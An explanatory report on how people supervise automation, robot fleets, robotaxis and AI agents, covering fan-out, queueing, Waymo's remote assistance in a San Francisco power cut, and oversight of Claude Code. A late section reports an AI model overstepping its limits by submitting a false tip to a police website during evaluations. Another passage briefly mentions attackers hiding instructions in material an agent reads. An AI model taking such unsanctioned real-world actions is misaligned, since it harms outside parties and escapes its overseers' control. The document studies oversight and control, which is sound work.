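Automation often needs a single decision from the operator rather than a complete takeover. The *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* is a design for such cases in air traffic control. In its example, two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The automation can turn one of them left, or use a shorter route to the right that would take the aircraft nearer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. A controller might get permission by calling a colleague in that sector, but the automation cannot make the call. It therefore has to decide whether, when and how to ask the controller.

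The automation's question should match the controller's level of work. Asking whether to turn the aircraft left or right would force the controller to study both routes. In the designers' version, the automation tells the controller that the best route passes 1.7 nautical miles closer to the next sector than allowed and that it has found no conflicting traffic there. It then asks whether that is acceptable. In the Joint Control Framework, this translates the automation's problem from level 3, where it plans, to level 5, where the controller works with goals.

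Three times limit when the automation can ask. It works backwards from the moment it needs an answer. It then subtracts a fixed response time, which gives the latest moment to ask. The earliest moment is a limit that the controller can adjust, because a question asked too far ahead may concern a conflict that never develops. With invented times, a request could go like this:

| Minutes:seconds | Event |
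|---|---|
| 0:00 | Automation finds the conflict and decides that a question would help |
| 2:00 | Earliest moment to ask, but the controller is on the telephone |
| 4:30 | Call ends, and the automation asks |
| 6:00 | Latest moment to ask |
| 8:00 | Latest moment for the answer |
| 8:30 | Aircraft has to start its turn |

The controller has 3 minutes and 30 seconds to answer instead of the guaranteed 2 minutes. If the call had lasted beyond 6:00, the automation would have turned the aircraft left without asking. It would also turn the aircraft left if the controller never answered. The aircraft would fly a few extra miles, but nobody would be in danger. The designers restrict the idea to such non-critical cases and leave emergencies to alarms and backup systems.

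The automation adapts the timing of its request to the controller but keeps the form the same, so that the controller knows what to expect. Without adaptive timing, the request would in effect be an alarm that sounds whenever the automation reaches a limit. The designers suggest using eye tracking and records of the controller's activity to find a good moment. But even if the automation could recognise the controller's process-in-focus, it could not predict whether a quiet moment would last. A more urgent problem may begin ten seconds after it asks, but it may lose the chance to ask if it waits for a better pause.

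The fixed response time also has to cover the call to the neighbouring sector, where another controller may be busy. The designers worked through one scripted scenario and did not test the concept with controllers, so suitable values for the three times are still unknown. A first trial could record how many questions the automation dropped as well as how many the controller left unanswered, because a system that rarely interrupts might seem helpful even if it routinely chooses the longer route.

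### Predicting when people want to switch

If a system could tell that an operator was about to change the division of work, it could offer the switch at the right moment. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of an upcoming switch in a version of chess called hand-and-brain. On each turn, a player acted either as the brain, naming a type of piece for an AI to move, or as the hand, choosing a move for the type of piece the AI named. The AI was Maia, a chess program that imitates human play, set to the level of an intermediate club player.

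The first version of the study had eight players from a local chess club. They made over 400 choices of role, but most of these kept the role from the previous turn. After the researchers removed turns on which the choice hardly mattered, 381 choices remained, of which 133 were switches. Before a switch, players' eyes ranged more widely over the board. A model that used gaze, facial expression and time, without chess-specific information, predicted switches with an F1 score of 0.65. The F1 score combines precision (the share of predicted switches that were real) with recall (the share of real switches that the model predicted):

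F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This result is weak evidence. The model used data from only seven players, because the eighth player's gaze data were unreliable. Turns from the same games appeared in both the training and the test data, so the model could have learned the habits of the players it was tested on.

A revised version has 21 players and 405 switches in 1,167 moves, and tests the model on players not in its training data. The F1 score fell to 0.53, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 56%. Switches made up 39% of the samples, so always predicting a switch would give a higher F1 score of 0.56, with a precision of 39% and a recall of 100%. The model could still distinguish switches to some extent. Given one sample from a switch and one from another turn, it would rank the switch as more likely about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With only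 gaze and timing, this fell to 51%, so most of the useful information came from the position on the board.

In the larger sample, players still looked around more before switching, but the link between switching and more critical positions disappeared. Nargund and colleagues suggest that a position can feel difficult to a player without being difficult by an objective measure. They recommend using predictions only to suggest a switch. With a precision of 50%, half of the suggestions would be unwanted.

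In both versions, players also made worse moves after switching. In the first, the average loss per move was 0.43 of a pawn after a switch and 0.33 otherwise. Switching may have distracted them, and some said they had to think about who should do what as well as about the position. They may also have switched when they were already in trouble. Players also didn't know their own preferences well, as only three of the eight original players chose roles in the game that matched what they had said beforehand.

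### Prepared plays and agreed rules

Teams can avoid some of this double thinking by preparing plays, a term borrowed from sport for patterns of coordinated action planned in advance. An operator supervising drones might call "search this area", and the automation would assign the aircraft and choose their routes within limits the operator has set. The National Academies report that plays reduced workload in several studies, even in situations they weren't designed for. They also note that researchers had not yet combined plays with more advanced AI, so the evidence comes mostly from simpler automation.

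Neerincx and colleagues recommend work agreements, which are made in advance, cover a whole period of work instead of a single action, and can specify when the division of work changes. They also advise combining plays and work agreements with training in realistic scenarios, where the team can practise the switches.

van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, worked out such rules for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. The automation carries out routine manoeuvres by itself and informs the operator afterwards. For actions critical to safety, it waits for approval or until a visible countdown runs out. The crew sets these rules before the mission and can lock critical actions so that nobody can switch them to automatic during it.

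The countdown weakens the rule, because the automation can carry out a "human-approved" action that no human has approved. If an action must never happen without consent, the automation should cancel it when the countdown ends. Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that operators may lose track of which mode applies. Two naval experts tried interfaces for two levels of automation and preferred different levels in different situations, and two more then assessed the mixed design. Opinions from four experts can reveal obvious flaws, but they can't establish how often a crew would confuse the modes.

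Plays and agreements are predictable, and people can rehearse them, but someone has to foresee the situation and recognise it when it comes. Live adaptation can respond to unexpected changes in the work, but its switches are less predictable. The two can be combined. For example, an agreement in a control room could let the automation take over routine radio transfers when there are more than 15 aircraft and return them when there are fewer than 10, with at least five minutes between switches. The automation could then choose a moment within the next minute that avoids interrupting a call, and announce the switch before making it. The controller could take the transfers back at any time. If controllers often did so soon after a switch, the team would have good reason to change the numbers.

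## Planning one person's supervision of many vehicles or AI agents

A controller who takes radio transfers back from the automation has one system to deal with, but someone who supervises ten delivery robots or a dozen AI agents may have several that need help at once. Planners must therefore decide how many machines one person can supervise and what a machine does while it waits for help.

### Neglect time and interaction time

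Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. Olsen and Goodrich combined the two in 2003 in a measure called fan-out, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) applies to robot swarms:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot works for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the operator can help five others before it needs attention again. The operator can therefore manage six robots, a number called the fan-out. Each robot takes up one sixth of the operator's time, which is the inverse of the fan-out. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. These robots took up about 43% and 60% of a person's time, so one operator could have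 managed two robots that could plan but only one that could not.

Operators can raise fan-out by giving one command to a whole group. If 2 minutes of work serve four robots, each robot takes half a minute of the operator's time, and fan-out rises from 6 to 21. But a mistaken command also goes to all four.

Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) notes that researchers have used the term for several measures, including the time until performance drops, the time a machine stands idle and the time it runs without intervention. A delivery robot that can stand safely on a pavement for an hour has a long neglect time if the standard is safety, but a short one if the standard is punctual delivery.

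### Waiting, lost awareness and link delay

One person can help six robots only if they need help one at a time. If all six need help at once and each takes 2 minutes, the last one waits 10 minutes. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues therefore added waiting time to the estimate in their work on operators of several uncrewed vehicles.

Queueing theory shows how much waiting to expect in ordinary operation. The table assumes that neglect and interaction times vary randomly around averages of 10 and 2 minutes (with exponential distributions), and that each robot's requests are independent of the others':

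| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait (minutes) | Robots working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 98% | 8.4 | 4.9 |

With six robots, about 70% of requests have to wait. Going from six to ten robots adds less than one working robot but almost triples the average wait. It also leaves the operator no time to look for problems that no robot has reported.

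An operator who returns to a robot after several minutes has to work out where it is and what it was doing. According to *FleetScape* (2026), larger drone fleets can raise workload and weaken awareness, because operators switch between single drones and the whole mission, often across separate camera feeds, data panels and maps. A slow link also lengthens each visit if the operator has to wait to see each command take effect. If catching up takes 40 seconds and the link adds 20, each visit lasts 3 minutes instead of 2, and fan-out drops from 6 to 4.3.

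An emergency can make a visit to one robot much longer. Johnsen and Park (2025) note that people can need 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. Nobody serves the other robots during that time.

### What remote assistants may decide

*Attune* (2026) describes two ways of supervising robots from a distance. Operators either monitor them continuously or manage by exception, responding when an alert comes. Companies that run robotaxis, driverless cars for paying passengers, rely mainly on requests from the car. In early 2026, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and the robotaxi companies Waymo, Tesla and Zoox described their arrangements in letters to the US senator Edward Markey:

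| Company | What a remote assistant may do | If assistants are busy or do not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths, which the car may reject | The car keeps control and often resolves the question itself; it pulls over if it loses a stable connection |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Requests wait in a queue |
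| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path, which the car may reject | The company makes fewer cars available, adds staff or uses another centre |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway |

In most of these arrangements, the automation makes the final driving decisions. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

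Waymo's letter gives the average time between a car's request and the answer as "a matter of seconds". The median one-way signal delay is 150 milliseconds from Waymo's US centres and 250 milliseconds from the Philippines, so the link accounts for little of that time. The letter gives no figure for the slowest answers, which matter most when a car is stopped in a junction.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. If each request takes 20 seconds to answer, one assistant can handle 43 cars only if each car goes at least 14 minutes between requests. The actual interval could be well over that, and not every car is on the road at once. Outsiders cannot check, because none of the seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned disclosed how often assistants intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

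Waymo's assistants work as a pool, so a car's request goes to whoever is free. Pooling handles chance clusters of requests much better than assigning each assistant 43 particular cars would, but it helps far less when a single event causes hundreds of cars to send requests at once.

A quick answer can also be wrong. The senator's office cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car could have rejected the advice, but that option helps only when its software detects the mistake.

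### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) gives these times:

| Time | Event |
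|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals, but its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own sites have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of cars from the streets |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The stops had various causes, including ordinary congestion, so the count does not measure the effect of the queue alone. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, a figure that matches the number of stops rather than the number of cars. It also reports that staff had to retrieve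 cars by hand at least 63 times, and that stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

A queue also formed on Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and that emergency staff waited 53 minutes in at least one case. The same event had increased both the number of cars that needed moving and the number of people asking Waymo to move them.

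A rough calculation shows why the pool of assistants could not keep up. If all 829 cars had requested help at the same moment and 70 assistants had needed 20 seconds for each, the last car would have waited almost 4 minutes, even with no requests from other cities. It might then have needed help again at the next junction.

Most crossings nevertheless went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. The confirmations had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". But software design and management are not entirely separate here, since the rule that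 made the cars wait was part of their design. Managers could have changed that rule as the fleet grew, or taken the cars off the road earlier.

More assistants would not have solved two other problems. First, the power cut also affected mobile networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), and a car without a connection cannot ask for help. Second, some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, argues that clearing such a jam may mean releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if assistants treat each car as independent. If assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, the first answer could go to a car that has no room to move.

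Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. That single decision lengthens the neglect time of every car in the region. An alert based on requests may still come late, because the surge began five hours after the first signals went dark. An alert based on the number of dark signals might have given managers more time.

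Missy Cummings, whose earlier research helped add waiting time to the fan-out estimate, sees the outage as a reason to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A regulator could require a test in which hundreds of cars request help at once, because a good average response time on a normal day does not predict how long cars will wait in an emergency.

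### How long AI agents work alone

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools, for example to run code or send messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long each turn of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

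A planner cannot simply put such times into the fan-out formula, because interaction time grows with the amount of work to check. If an agent works for 45 minutes and its result takes 15 minutes to review, one person can supervise four agents. If it works for three hours and the review takes one hour, the number is still four. If a faster model does the 45-minute job in 15 minutes, the number drops to two, because the review still takes 15 minutes.

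Users changed how they supervised as they gained experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with automatic approval of every action | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

People who approve each action rarely need to interrupt the agent because they can stop it at the next prompt, but people who let it run have to step in while it is working. Anthropic therefore interprets the two trends as a shift from approving steps to monitoring the work.

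Frequent approvals can also be a weak form of supervision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If one of an agent's 100 actions would delete the wrong files, a user who approves all 100 without reading them won't prevent the deletion. A user who follows the agent's progress instead of approving each action may notice where the work is heading.

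This makes Anthropic's interpretation plausible, but the data do not establish it. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more interruptions. The default settings require new users to approve every action, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Users provided missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

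Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. As with Waymo's cars, these questions help only if the machine detects that it needs help, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

### What the logs leave out

A log of approvals and interruptions looks the same whether a user watched an agent for half an hour and saw nothing wrong or was away from the desk. It also leaves out any review the user does later in another program. To find out how closely users supervise an agent, researchers would need records of what was on users' screens, or a test in which they plant an error and measure how long users take to stop the agent.

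The logs contain even less information about agents that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic sees their individual actions but cannot reliably connect them into sessions, so it may miss a series of actions that look harmless individually but are harmful together. It often cannot tell whether an action was real or part of a test. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of actions, but the true share is probably lower because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

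The figures also come from one company's products between late 2025 and early 2026. They mostly concern programming, where people can test the result. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

### When output grows faster than review

Programmers usually check each other's work before it becomes part of a product. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments and approves. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, they had done so:

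| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.1 times as many |
| Pull requests in total | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who review | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | From 89% to 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | From 19% to 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | From 39% to 21% |

The number of pull requests without human review rose faster than their percentage because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. Later there were 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of those had no human review, a ninefold increase.

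The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each person did about as much careful review as before, although a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say. Developers reviewed some of the extra work more lightly and left the rest to AI.

The company did not withdraw a larger share of changes afterwards. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but withdrawals do not capture undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain. If the AI reviewers are good, some of the human review may have been unnecessary, but the study does not show how many errors either kind of reviewer caught.

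Open code repositories show a smaller gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable use of AI, and the rate for those with detectable use was typically 8 percentage points lower. For developers the study calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before AI agents spread, so agents cannot explain the whole gap.

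AI review does not clearly solve the shortage. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and those who used AI review did not find it easier to keep up. Overloaded teams may be more likely to adopt it, which would hide a benefit. Some developers said it helped them understand changes and decide which to read first, but they also worried about overreliance.

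A manager can calculate the shortage before setting a target for output:

reviewers needed = changes per week × time per review ÷ review time per person

If a company has 300 changes to review each week, each review takes 20 minutes, and each reviewer has 5 hours a week for reviewing, it needs 20 reviewers. With 3.1 times as many changes, it needs 62, unless it decides which changes don't need human review.

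### Stopping an agent and noticing in time

In July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The incident was one of several in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during Anthropic's evaluations and internal use.

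Anthropic could stop the model at any time, but stopping it could prevent the tip only if someone noticed before the model submitted the form. After that, stopping the model could prevent further tips but could not take this one back. An early warning could still have limited the harm by letting the police discard the tip before anyone spent time on it.

A stop button changes neither limit. To find out whether people control an agent, an evaluator should measure how long it takes to discover an unwanted action, how long it then takes to warn those affected, and how long the agent takes to stop. The two months cover both discovery and reporting, so they do not show which was slower.

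Occasional checks are slow to find rare actions. If an agent takes an unwanted action in one session a day, and reviewers read a random 1% of its sessions, they will take an average of 100 days to find one, even if they recognise the action whenever they see it. Reading 5% shortens this to 20 days. If the action involves sending a message to an outside website, an automatic search for all such messages could find it within minutes, provided that somebody had thought to search for them.

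After discovering such cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That removes the need to notice this kind of action in time, but it also makes the tests less realistic.

### Supervision at machine speed

Some researchers doubt that a person can meaningfully supervise very capable AI. Jonas Lundberg and Magnus Bång put this doubt in the title of *The AGI power dilemma*, an article in volume 207 of *Safety Science* that Linköping University's *Jonas Lundberg* page lists under 2027. The full title calls the safety that humans in the loop provide an illusion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

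Speed alone is a strong reason for this doubt. Suppose an agent takes one action per second and a person needs 10 seconds to judge each action. The person can check one action in ten with one agent, or one in a hundred with ten agents. If the agents wait for approval, they lose most of their speed, and whoever pays for them will want to remove the wait. If they don't wait, the person learns of most actions too late to prevent them. Either way, an organisation can truthfully say that a human supervises its agents even though that human decides very little.

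Few actions need a decision, however. In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At one action per second, that is about 29 an hour. If only these need approval and each takes 30 seconds, one agent takes up about a quarter of a person's time. The 0.8% is Claude's rough estimate and covers only single actions, and a hundred small, reversible changes can together do damage that is hard to undo. But a rule that held every form for approval before it went to an outside website would have let someone stop the false tip without watching the rest of the agent's work.

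People can also decide about many cases at once. If confirming a dark traffic signal takes 20 seconds per car, doing it for 800 cars takes almost four and a half hours. Deciding how all the cars should behave in a blacked-out region might take a manager 10 minutes. For less urgent work, an agent can collect its questions and ask them together at a suitable moment. Because a batched decision has greater consequences than a single approval, it needs more care and a quick way to withdraw it if the first few cars run into trouble.

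Another reply is to let software check everything and send only unusual cases to people. The programmer Willison agrees that Claude Code's auto mode is better than making people click "OK" every few steps, which it is meant to replace. But auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases under discussion. Willison worries more about instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. Review by exception is weak against this, because the attacker can try to make the action look ordinary. It works better when people also inspect a random sample of the cases the software let through.

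Some machines should not depend on human control in real time. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for specialists in medical regulation, gives the example of an eye-surgery robot, where a person who intervenes may know too little about the robot's state and have too little time to decide. The chapter recommends continuous oversight and periodic checks afterwards. This protects later patients more than the one being operated on, so the robot has to be very safe before anyone uses it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) goes further, saying organisations should establish whether meaningful supervision is possible at all in a given use, since in some cases no existing method is sufficient.

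Where supervision is possible but scarce, an organisation can limit the work to what people can handle, as Zoox does with its cars. A software company could likewise stop its agents from starting new changes whenever the review queue exceeds two days. This reduces output, and the benefit is hard to see when nothing goes wrong. The company that He and colleagues studied instead maintained its output and began approving some changes automatically.
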